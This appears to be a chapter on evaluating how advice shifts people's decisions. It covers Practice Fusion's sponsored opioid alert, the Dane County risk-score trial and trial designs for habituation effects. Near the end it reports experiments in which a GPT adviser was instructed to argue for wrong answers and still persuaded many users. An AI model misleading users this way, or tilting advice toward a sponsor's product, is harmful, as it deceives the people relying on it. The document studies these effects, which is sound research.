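Prescribing by the Practice Fusion doctors fell by 15% when the alert came in. Taken alone, that would suggest the alert reduced the use of the drugs it was meant to sell. The long-acting share of their opioid claims also fell, from 4.4% to 3.8%, so these averages don't show the shift the company reported. The company's figures covered only the first months and were not limited to Medicare patients, which may explain the difference. The company also had an incentive to report results that would please its client.

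At the same meeting, Practice Fusion showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had reported less pain, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. Patients on the strongest drugs often have the pain that is hardest to treat, so this comparison has a similar weakness and is less damning than it looks.

### Doctors who saw the alert and doctors who did not

Practice Fusion also admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That difference alone doesn't show that the alerts increased prescribing, because two of the three alerts appeared because a patient was in pain. Suppose the alerts have no effect, and doctors everywhere prescribe these drugs to 2% of patients with lasting pain and 0.1% of other patients. In a clinic where half the patients have lasting pain, the rate is 1.05%. In a skin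 clinic where none do, the follow-up alert never appears and the rate is 0.1%. The clinic that gets the alerts still prescribes at about ten times the rate of the other.

Comparing only patients with the same recorded pain scores would help less than expected. Only doctors who saw the alerts were prompted to record scores, so the alerts affected which patients had a score on file. A patient with mild back pain might have a score of 4 at a practice with the alerts and no score at one without them.

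Prosecutors still concluded that the alert led to additional prescriptions. A heading in the statement of facts says so, but the only evidence under it is the comparison of rates. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) makes a stronger claim, inferring from the higher rate that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions". Practice Fusion would have had to admit this stronger claim only if it broke the agreement. The prosecution didn't depend on the claim, because the law forbids taking payment to recommend a drug whether or not the recommendation leads to more prescriptions.

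### What the other doctors' records add

Li and Zhou used doctors on other software to account for the general decline in claims. Claims fell by 3.6 per doctor in that group and by 2.5 among Practice Fusion doctors, a difference of 1.1. The same before-and-after comparison of two groups would suit the airline bookings. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, they estimated that Practice Fusion doctors had 5.9% more claims, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. The comparison includes every doctor who had adopted the software, whether or not an alert appeared, which avoids the problem that alerts may appear because patients are already in pain.

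An average of 0.8 claims for each of the 5,401 doctors comes to roughly 4,300 a year. The study covers only some of the platform's users and only their Medicare patients, so the prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands is plausible for the whole platform over nearly three years.

Some evidence supports the assumption that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the alert. Practice Fusion doctors did not significantly increase their prescriptions of short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, which the alert was not meant to promote. Doctors had also chosen their software before the alert existed, and few ever switched. But Li and Zhou had only three years of data from before the launch, so they tested whether the result would hold if the groups had drifted apart for other reasons. It remained statistically significant with yearly divergences up to three quarters the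 size of the largest one before the launch, but with a divergence of the full size it was significant only at the looser 10% level.

The gap grew to 11.6% after Practice Fusion removed the alert. Li and Zhou attribute this to habits that doctors had formed. They found a similar gap among doctors who had moved to a new city and so had mostly new patients, which is evidence against the gap persisting because patients were already dependent on the drugs. But a gap that widened after the alert was removed could also mean that prescribing in the two groups would have diverged anyway. For example, practices that paid for their software might have been larger and quicker to tighten their opioid rules. There is fairly good evidence that the alert raised prescribing while it ran, but weaker evidence that the effect lasted.

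### The trial that would have settled it

Practice Fusion could have measured the effect directly. Practice Fusion (2015) reported in a press release that it had divided more than 20,000 providers into intervention and control groups for vaccine alerts it ran with the drug company Merck. Researchers can randomly withhold advice even in settings as sensitive as a court, by giving a judge a risk score in some cases and not in others.

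In a provision-randomized trial of the pain alert, the software would apply the same rules in every practice. It would show the alert as designed in a randomly chosen half of the practices and only log when the alert would have appeared in the rest. The two groups would have similar patients and face the same guidelines and news, so any difference in extended-release prescribing beyond chance would be the drift.

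Randomizing whole practices is better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who picks up a habit from one patient's alert may apply it to the next patient, who had no alert. The main comparison should cover all patients in each practice. Comparing only patients who triggered the follow-up alert would bring back the problem with pain scores, since doctors in the silent half would record fewer of them. A third group could see the same pain questions with a menu that follows the guidelines, which would separate the effect of the menu from the effect of asking about pain.

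The number of doctors needed is large. The sample-size formula for choices also works for yearly counts if their variance replaces 0.5 × 0.5. In Li and Zhou's data, the standard deviation was about 33 claims per doctor, so detecting a difference of 0.8 would take

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 33² / 0.8² ≈ 27,000 doctors per group

Colleagues in a practice tend to prescribe alike, which raises the number of providers a trial needs. Adjusting for each doctor's earlier prescribing lowers that number, probably by a good deal. The company had enough providers, since 97,000 received the alerts, but a hospital testing the alert on its own staff would not have. Such a trial would also be hard to justify to anyone who had seen the emails, because an alert designed to sell opioids against medical guidelines should be removed.

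### Records that an evaluator should ask for

Prosecutors established the purpose of the alert from documents. These prove intent rather than effect, but they also tell an evaluator which option to treat as favoured and which outcome to measure, before any prescribing data come in. The contract alone would have been reassuring, since it promised to follow the guidelines. The useful records were the ones around it:

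- The source of the money. Purdue paid from the marketing budgets of its three extended-release brands, and an internal form gave the objective as growing those prescriptions, as the Department of Justice set out in Purdue's plea agreement.
- Sales forecasts and success measures, including anything that staff presented only in person.
- Drafts of the alert, with the name and job of whoever proposed each change, and any guidelines that the designers read and did not follow.
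- Reports to the sponsor after launch. Purdue asked specifically whether the alerts changed prescribing.
- Start and end dates. Purdue had contracted for one year, to June 2017, but the alert stayed up for almost two more.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million to settle allegations about the pain alert, thirteen other sponsored alert deals, and false certification of its software, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Because the sum covered all of these, it doesn't measure the harm done by the pain alert. The company had to publish the underlying documents and get an independent organization's approval before running any new sponsored alert.

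An evaluator should get such records directly, not through the people who run the program. Practice Fusion repeatedly told investigators that it had found nothing troubling. Even Purdue's lawyers had trouble getting a full account. One of them raised doubts at the December 2016 meeting and considered pausing the program. The Practice Fusion employee who had earned a commission on the deal then gathered the material for the legal review, and that material did not explain the program's commercial objective.

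## Withholding a risk score from a judge at random

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether judges received a risk score, a design that would also have suited the pain alert. Nobody earned a commission on the score's recommendations, so no option was commercially favoured. The trial is still the clearest real-world example of what researchers can measure by withholding advice.

People who are arrested and held in Dane County appear before a judicial officer, usually within a few days. The officer chooses between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before going free. Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, since some people pay it and go home.

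The score is the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built from records of past cases. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates from 1 to 6 both the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, and flags a raised risk of a new violent crime. A county formula then combines these ratings with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

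### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff calculated the score for every one. The judge received a printout with the score, the recommendation and the criminal history they were based on only if the case number was even, and received no printout for odd-numbered cases. Prosecutors couldn't see the numbers in advance, so they couldn't move a case from one group to the other.

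The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 1,891 cases from its first year that were a person's first arrest. Both papers tracked whether people missed a court date (18% of cases), were arrested for a new crime (25%) or were arrested for a new violent crime (5%). These rates come from the updated data used in the 2024 paper.

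When the judge had the printout, the prosecution and defence lawyers had access to it too, according to the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the recommendation, a convenient summary of the person's record, and any arguments the lawyers based on them.

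### Two shifts that nearly cancelled out

Because staff calculated the score even when the judge didn't see it, the evaluator can sort both groups by what the score recommended. The counts published by Ben-Michael and colleagues give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
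| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Judges who saw the score imposed cash bail about 3 points less often when the recommendation was leniency and about 8 points more often when it was cash bail. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall rate in the bottom row barely moved and doesn't show the score's influence. Taken separately, the two estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of roughly 7 points down to no change for the first and 1 to 16 points up for the second. The evidence is stronger when the two groups are combined: decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0.

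The score recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while judges without it imposed cash bail in 25%, a gap of 11 points. Showing judges the score reduced their disagreements with its recommendations by about a fifth (5.6 of 30.1 points). If judges were equally likely to yield to harsher and more lenient recommendations, cash bail should have risen by about a fifth of 11 points, or 2 points. The observed rise of 0.4 points is compatible with a 2-point rise, because its 95% interval runs from about −3.5 to 4.3.

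The effect may have differed between men and women. In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, the rate of cash bail was lower for women when the judge had the score (16.2%, compared with 20.9% without it) and higher for men (28.2%, compared with 26.4%). The study included only 400 women, and the difference between these two changes could be due to chance. Using a fuller model, Imai and colleagues found that the gap between men and women widened significantly in some risk groups, but they treat the pattern as suggestive. They found no discernible effect on racial differences.

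Averages also don't show changes in consistency. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an early report on the trial, found that the type and amount of bail varied less when judges had the printout. The researchers called this effect strong and the shifts in severity mild.

### Errors that nobody can observe

A change in decisions can be an improvement or a mistake. To tell which, the researchers use potential outcomes, a notation for what would happen in the same case under different conditions:

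- Z is 1 if the judge gets the printout and 0 if not.
- A is the recommendation, 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. It is known in every case.
- D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the printout, and D(0) the decision without it. Only one of them ever happens.
- Y(0) is 1 if the person would go on to, say, commit a new crime after getting a signature bond, and 0 if not. The zero here refers to the signature bond, not to the missing printout.

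The effect of the score on decisions is the average of D(1) minus the average of D(0), and the difference between the two groups' cash bail rates estimates it.

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then offends, which shows up in the records. A false positive is imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that, because the person didn't get a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which outcomes are visible. Using the behaviour of released people with similar records to estimate false positives would be risky, because the judge may have seen something worrying in the police affidavit that isn't in the data.

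Randomization gets around the problem when the goal is only to compare the two groups. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Some of them get a signature bond, where the records show that they behaved, and the rest get cash bail unnecessarily. If the visible part grows by one point, the hidden part must shrink by one point:

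change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, for example, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge did not see the score, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge did. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, although nobody can identify the people it was imposed on. Signature bonds followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together the two errors fell by just under 2 points.

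The 95% interval for this simple calculation runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, so it is not convincing evidence of an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated outcomes and adjusted for the details of each case, found no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes, overall or by race or sex. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the trial's first year could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

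The method assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice between signature bond and cash bail. This assumption would fail if, for example, judges also responded to a high score by ordering closer monitoring. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decisions in later cases.

### The score or a language model in the judge's place

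The recommendation is known in every case, so the researchers could ask how the score would have done alone, even though no one in the trial let it decide a case.

Where the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter for comparing them. In the group without the printout, the judge gave a signature bond to 195 people for whom the score recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the score recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results for the score that these 89 cases could imply.

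Sometimes the score alone would impose more unnecessary cash bails than the judge even if every unknown outcome favored the score. Suppose 137 of the 195 people behaved well. The score alone would have imposed 137 unnecessary cash bails that the judge avoided. At best for the score, all 89 people whose outcomes are unknown would also have behaved well, and it would have spared them cash bail. The score would still have imposed 48 more unnecessary cash bails than the judge, or about 5% of the 943 cases.

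The second group narrows the range further. Judges who saw the score gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom it recommended them, so the researchers could observe more outcomes. Because the groups are alike except for chance differences, they can also use these outcomes to learn something about the unknown cases in the first group.

Using the actual data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For new violent crimes, the score's total error rate was also significantly higher. Whether the judge was clearly preferable depended on the weight given to each error. When the outcome was a missed court date, an unnecessary cash bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much as a wrongly granted signature bond. For new violent crimes, 0.35 times was enough. The score was not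 clearly preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

Researchers can use the same records to test any other decision rule without a new trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, explained the risks on both sides, and gave it the information used to calculate the score. Llama 3 also imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the human judge, in every group by race and sex, and made more errors overall. They tested one prompt on a model that is now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The judge also had information that Llama 3 lacked, including the police affidavit and sometimes details about the person's job and family.

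They also looked for cases in which showing the judge the score would help. The best simple rule they found was to show it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high ratings on both scales. That rule would have lowered the error rate for new crimes by only about 1 point.

### The full trial and other courts

The final report used the full two and a half years of cases and confirmed that the score changed judges' decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, Danser and colleagues found that the share with a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the score was available. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. In the group with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

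Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score separated risky people from safe ones poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have prevented little misbehavior. By their estimate, only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. This also weakens the earlier definition of a correct decision, which counts cash bail as correct for someone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if that person would also reoffend after paying bail.

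The county ended the randomization before it had these results. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 3, 2020, staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. Without a comparison group, a similar trial could no longer detect whether judges came to rely on the score more over the following years.

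Results elsewhere are similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found little sign that judges rely too much on them. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

The review also shows why random assignment matters. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high after courts adopted risk assessment tools. If half of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would lower the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk score are often trying to jail fewer people in other ways at the same time, which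 could explain some of the drop.

These modest effects are not a good guide to how much advice can change people's decisions in general. A judge hears lawyers argue both sides and has decided many similar cases, whereas someone asking a chatbot which insurance to buy may have no other source.

### A six-point rise with two explanations

Withholding advice doesn't show how much of its effect comes from a lean. In a simplified example, a judge decides whether to detain or release people in 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without. Without advice, the judge detains 250 people and releases 750, of whom 150 commit a new crime. With advice, the judge detains 310, an increase of 6 percentage points.

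The extra 60 detentions might all come from the adviser correctly warning the judge about 60 of the 150 people who would have offended. Or the adviser might have an interest in filling the jail and warn about 60 people regardless of risk. Since a fifth of the released people offend, about 12 of those 60 would have offended and 48 would not.

| Per 1,000 cases | No advice | Accurate warnings | Indiscriminate warnings |
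|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 250 | 310 | 310 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 90 | 138 |
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 600 | 552 |

The drift toward detention is 6 points whether the warnings are accurate or indiscriminate, so distinguishing the two requires data on outcomes as well as decisions. With accurate warnings, the number of people released without a new crime stays at 600, so unnecessary detentions don't increase. With indiscriminate warnings, that number falls by 48, so 48 more people are jailed unnecessarily.

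Real advice usually falls somewhere in between, where outcomes are less helpful for judging whether the adviser was honest. If 40 of the extra 60 people would have offended and 20 would not, the adviser may have been honest and right two times out of three, or it may have given 40 accurate warnings and added 20 to please a sponsor. To compare the result with what accurate advice would produce, an evaluator would need a standard for how accurate honest advice could have been. They would also need a view on how many unnecessary detentions are acceptable to prevent one crime, and honest advisers can disagree about that.

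A more direct solution is to vary the advice's content as well, by adding a third group of judges who get advice from the same system without the sponsor's interest.

A trial can also miss a lean because another effect cancels it out. If accurate advice would have lowered detention by 5 points and a lean toward harshness added 5, the trial would find no change. Something like this may have happened in Dane County on a smaller scale. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless missed court dates and new crimes are considered much worse than needlessly harsh decisions. A milder version of the score might have reduced cash bail, but a trial that only compares cases with and without the score cannot show whether it would have.

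## A trial design for effects that grow with repeated use

People's response to advice can change as they get used to it, but few trials check whether it does. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance from papers published since 2023. Every trial included people who used the assistance more than once, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. Only 51 trials (18.6%) took steps to measure whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted afterwards. This count is somewhat uncertain because an AI research tool read the papers first and one person checked its answers, changing them on this point for 36 trials.

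A short trial misses any drift that builds up with use, and it overestimates long-run drift if users learn to distrust the adviser.

### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing what people would do at the same moment after different histories of advice. Y(past, now) is the average result at a given decision. "Past" is 1 if people had the advice for every earlier decision and 0 if they never had it. "Now" is 1 if they have the advice for the current decision and 0 if they don't.

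- The global effect is τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). It compares people who have always had the advice with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect is δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the change when people get the advice for the first time.
- The habituation effect is Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1), the difference between long-time users and first-time users who both have the advice now.
- The skilling effect is λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which is what remains when long-time users lose the advice.

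Adding δ and Δ cancels Y(0, 1), so the global effect equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.

In the paper's worked models, a decision scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. To measure drift, an evaluator can instead score it 1 if the person chose the favoured option and 0 if not. Wang and Baiocchi don't make this change, but their definitions allow it. It also removes the need for their assumption that advice affects the outcome only through the decision, because the choice is now the outcome. But the new scores don't measure whether decisions got better or worse. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of a commercial interest can use the same advice without that interest as the comparison condition, instead of no advice.

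Suppose that, six months into a trial, 40% of people who have never had the advice choose the favoured option, compared with 45% of those getting the advice for the first time and 55% of those who have had it throughout. The immediate effect is 5 points and the habituation effect is 10, for a global effect of 15. A study lasting a single chat session would find only the immediate effect, which is a third of the total.

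If the long-time users lose the advice and 44% of them still choose the favoured option, the skilling effect is 4 points, and the other 11 of the 15 points of drift depend on the advice being there. The name "skilling effect" fits the original scoring, where a negative value means that people decide worse alone than if they had never had help. With the new scoring, 4 points could reflect a habit, a belief that the adviser planted, or a well-founded discovery that the option is good. Li and Zhou suggested that habit was why the gap in opioid prescribing outlasted Practice Fusion's pain alert.

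The remaining 4 points also affect simpler measurements. If an evaluator switched the advice off and watched the same people, their share would fall from 55% to 44%. The evaluator would then estimate the drift at 11 points instead of 15.

Separating the effects also helps to explain a trend. Suppose that in the first six months of the trial the immediate effect grows from 3 points to 5, and the global effect from 3 to 15. Habituation accounts for 10 points of the 12-point increase in the global effect, and the other 2 come from changes that would have happened without repeated use, such as a different mix of customers.

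### Staggered starts and staggered stops

In a stepped wedge trial, which is familiar in medicine, participants start a treatment at different, randomly chosen times. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that begin with the treatment and stop at different times, and call the result a stepped double wedge. The evaluator first divides the trial into rounds, with one decision per person in each. Chance then assigns every person to one of the schedules. With four rounds there are eight schedules, and the paper's formula for group sizes divides 1,000 people among them as follows:

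| Schedule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | advice | advice | advice | advice | 149 |
| Start in round 2 | – | advice | advice | advice | 120 |
| Start in round 3 | – | – | advice | advice | 127 |
| Start in round 4 | – | – | – | advice | 145 |
| Stop in round 2 | advice | – | – | – | 85 |
| Stop in round 3 | advice | advice | – | – | 91 |
| Stop in round 4 | advice | advice | advice | – | 105 |
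| Never | – | – | – | – | 178 |

In round 3, the evaluator can estimate all four effects from these groups:

- People with advice in every round so far are the "always" group and those who will stop in round 4.
- People with no advice so far are the "never" group and those who will start in round 4.
- First-time users are those who start in round 3.
- People who have just lost the advice are those who stop in round 3.

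Each effect is a difference between two groups in the share of people choosing the favoured option. The global effect is the share among people with advice in every round minus the share among people with no advice. The immediate effect is the share among first-time users minus the share among people with no advice. Habituation is the share among people with advice in every round minus the share among first-time users. The skilling effect is the share among people who have just lost the advice minus the share among people who never had it.

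The formula sets the group sizes to minimize the worst-case total error of the four estimates. People with no advice so far appear in three of the four comparisons, so the "never" group is the largest. People who have just lost the advice appear in only one, so the "stop" groups are small.

The drawback is that the main comparison uses fewer people as the trial goes on. Those who started in round 2 are neither new nor long-time users by round 3, so none of the four estimates includes them. By round 4, the estimate of the global effect compares 149 people with 178, about a third of the sample. A simpler trial that gave half of the 1,000 people advice throughout would compare 500 with 500. The double wedge would need about three times as many people to match that precision in round 4.

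Smaller effects are harder to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the 10 points of habituation in round 4 alone would take about 2,700 people in total, and detecting the 4 points that remain after removal would take about 18,500. Pooling several rounds would lower these numbers, but many hospitals or small companies could not run such a trial. If an evaluator only wants the global effect, the simpler trial is better.

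Each person's assignment also has to follow them from one decision to the next. The software can store each person's schedule and move one step along it at each decision. If colleagues might influence each other by talking about the advice, the evaluator should give everyone in the same office or clinic the same schedule.

Wang and Baiocchi designed their method for a tool that gives one recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. A chatbot writes free text and may adapt to its user, and the deployer may update it partway through. Random schedules would still show how access to the chatbot changed people's choices, but the habituation effect would combine changes in the users with changes in the chatbot.

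### When chance decides each choice separately

A cheaper design randomizes whether the person gets advice on each decision. In the review, 52 of the 274 trials randomized at this level. The Dane County trial of a risk score did too. Imai and colleagues found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected decisions in later cases, but their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

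With this design, everyone has had the advice in about half of their earlier decisions, so nobody is a long-time user or a non-user. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the resulting estimate is biased whenever people's responses steadily rise or steadily fall with the number of times they have had advice.

They calculate the bias in a simple model of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The probability that a person follows the advice is

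q + β₁ × Z + β₂ × S × Z

Here q is the probability of making the recommended choice without seeing the advice, Z is 1 if the person sees it now, and S is a running average of past exposure. S starts at 0 and updates after each decision:

new S = ρ × old S + (1 − ρ) × old Z

ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means habits form more slowly. S climbs towards 1 for someone who always gets the advice and settles around 0.5 for someone who gets it half the time.

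To apply this to drift, we assume the adviser always recommends the favoured option, so following the advice means choosing it. The earlier example then has q = 0.40, β₁ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.10. A long-time user chooses the favoured option with probability 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.55. In the trial, S is only about 0.5, so the probability is about 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.50 with advice and 0.40 without it. In the long run, the evaluator would measure a drift of about 10 percentage points, whereas full use of the advice would produce 15.

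In general, if people get the advice with probability p, the long-run estimate is too low by (1 − p) × β₂. Showing the advice in 90% of decisions would reduce the error from 5 points to 1, but would leave few unassisted decisions for comparison. The paper's formula also has a factor of 2μ − 1, where μ is the share of recommendations that are correct, because following bad advice lowers a score based on correctness. The factor is 1 here because the adviser always recommends the favoured option.

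The error is already large in a trial of ordinary length. With 28 decisions per person and ρ = 0.9, the estimate would average 8.3 points, but the true effect by the 28th decision would be 14.4 points for someone who always had the advice.

This model assumes that advice has no effect on decisions made without it. If 44% of long-time users kept choosing the favoured option after losing the advice, the unassisted decisions in the trial would shift too. Half the exposure might raise the share of those decisions that pick the favoured option from 40% to 42%, which would lower the estimate from 10 points to 8.

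The trial instead overstates long-run drift if people learn to ignore the adviser. With an immediate effect of 5 points and a habituation effect of −4, long-run drift is 1 point, but the trial's estimate would be about 3. An evaluator therefore can't treat the result as a lower limit.

Despite the bias, randomizing each decision can be the better choice in a small trial because the double wedge gives noisier estimates. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, when β₂ was 0.10, the double wedge had the lower typical error for the average global effect only in trials with more than about 833 people. The threshold was about 175 people when β₂ was 0.20 and 3,678 when it was 0.05. The median trial that randomized each decision had between 27 and 28 people. But a trial that randomizes each decision can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects unless the evaluator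 assumes a particular model of how people change.

### What Google learned from search ads

Companies that run websites faced the same problem earlier. Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, made them less willing to click on ads later. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two methods they used on Google's search pages.

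One method shows two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the ads for months, then adds a "post-period" in which both groups see the same version. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. If the shared version is the old one, this difference corresponds to the skilling effect.

The drawback is having to wait until the end. In the other method, one group sees the changed ads every day, and a new random set of users sees them each day. Each day's new users come from a large pool that normally sees the old ads, so comparing the two groups on the same day measures the habituation effect while it is still developing. In ten such changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The running average S in the automation-bias model follows the same shape of curve.

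Users learned to discount bad ads. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien report that users' willingness to click changed depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to. Partly because of such results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. However, people usually recognize a bad ad within seconds of clicking it, but may not discover for decades that they took bad advice about a pension.

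### Whether people learn to discount a bad adviser

Quick feedback made a large difference in the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, in chats of up to five minutes, and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for.

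In the first four chats, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The screen showed the correct answer after each chat in Experiment 1 (123 students) but not in Experiment 2 (128 students). Because these experiments took place at different times, Experiment 3 randomly assigned students to see the correct answers or not. It also made persuasion harder in the fifth chat by using the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth chat.

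| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect on the adviser's influence. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, students discounted the bad adviser, but only partly in Experiment 1. These students had been unsure of their final question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The share who switched was 55 points above that level when the adviser had always been right, and still 21 points above it when the adviser had always been wrong.

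Students could recognize some bad arguments. In the first chat of Experiment 2, the adviser persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Students seem to have rejected some false claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. At the end, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one, although the two had been about equally persuasive in the final chat.

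Even students who knew the adviser was bad couldn't tell why. In Experiment 1, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at 5.7 out of 7 for making honest mistakes and 5.9 for following instructions to mislead. A customer who notices a few poor recommendations may likewise blame them on incompetence and miss the adviser's interest in the sale.

Trust also seems to start high. Experiment 4 used GPT-5 and adults from an online panel, all of whom got feedback. In the first chat, before the AI had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. In the final chat, it persuaded 90% if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 50% in the first chat, and their track record made no significant difference. In terms of the double wedge, AI advice may have a large immediate effect that leaves little room for habituation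 to add to it.

The adviser had no favoured option, so these experiments measure how much people follow advice, not whether their decisions drift in one direction. The students had no money at stake, and five short chats in one session can't show what happens over months. Still, the results give reason to doubt that users will correct an adviser's commercial bias on their own. For example, a slightly overpriced insurance plan works as well as its rival, and the customer never sees what the rival would have cost. An evaluator could test whether feedback helps users correct the bias by showing a random half of them, some time after each purchase, how the alternatives compared.

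### Drift in answers given before the advice

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that a consistent lean in an AI's advice can spread to judgments people make before they see the advice. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. In exactly half of the sets, the average was more sad. The AI was trained on human answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it exaggerated this lean, choosing "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

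Fifty people first did the task alone and said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The first answer in each trial is the important one. "More sad" made up 50.7% of first answers in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. That final share was 11.5 points higher than when people worked alone, a shift about three quarters the size of the AI's 15-point lean towards "more sad".

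This is close to a skilling effect, since people had seen the AI's answers to earlier sets but not to the current one. The match is imperfect because the baseline comes from the same people at an earlier time, and they knew the AI's answer was coming. A separate group that saw other people's answers didn't drift significantly, which makes practice or tiredness an unlikely explanation. But those human answers leaned only about 5 points towards "more sad", so that group had less of a lean to pick up.

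Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels for two more groups to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their label. The share of "more sad" responses rose from 50.5% to 55.3% in the group shown the AI's answers labeled as human, and from 49.0% to 54.6% in the group shown human answers labeled as AI. Both the size of the bias in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have mattered.

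In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm gave answers about 25 percentage points too high. Fifty people who worked with only this algorithm for five blocks came to overestimate by 5 points on average, and the error grew by about a point per block. Another group worked with an accurate algorithm, and the estimates they made before seeing its answers became more accurate, so good advice can also have a lasting effect.

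A group of 120 people who tried several algorithms said the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two had changed their judgments equally. Asking users whether an adviser has swayed them therefore cannot replace comparing their choices.

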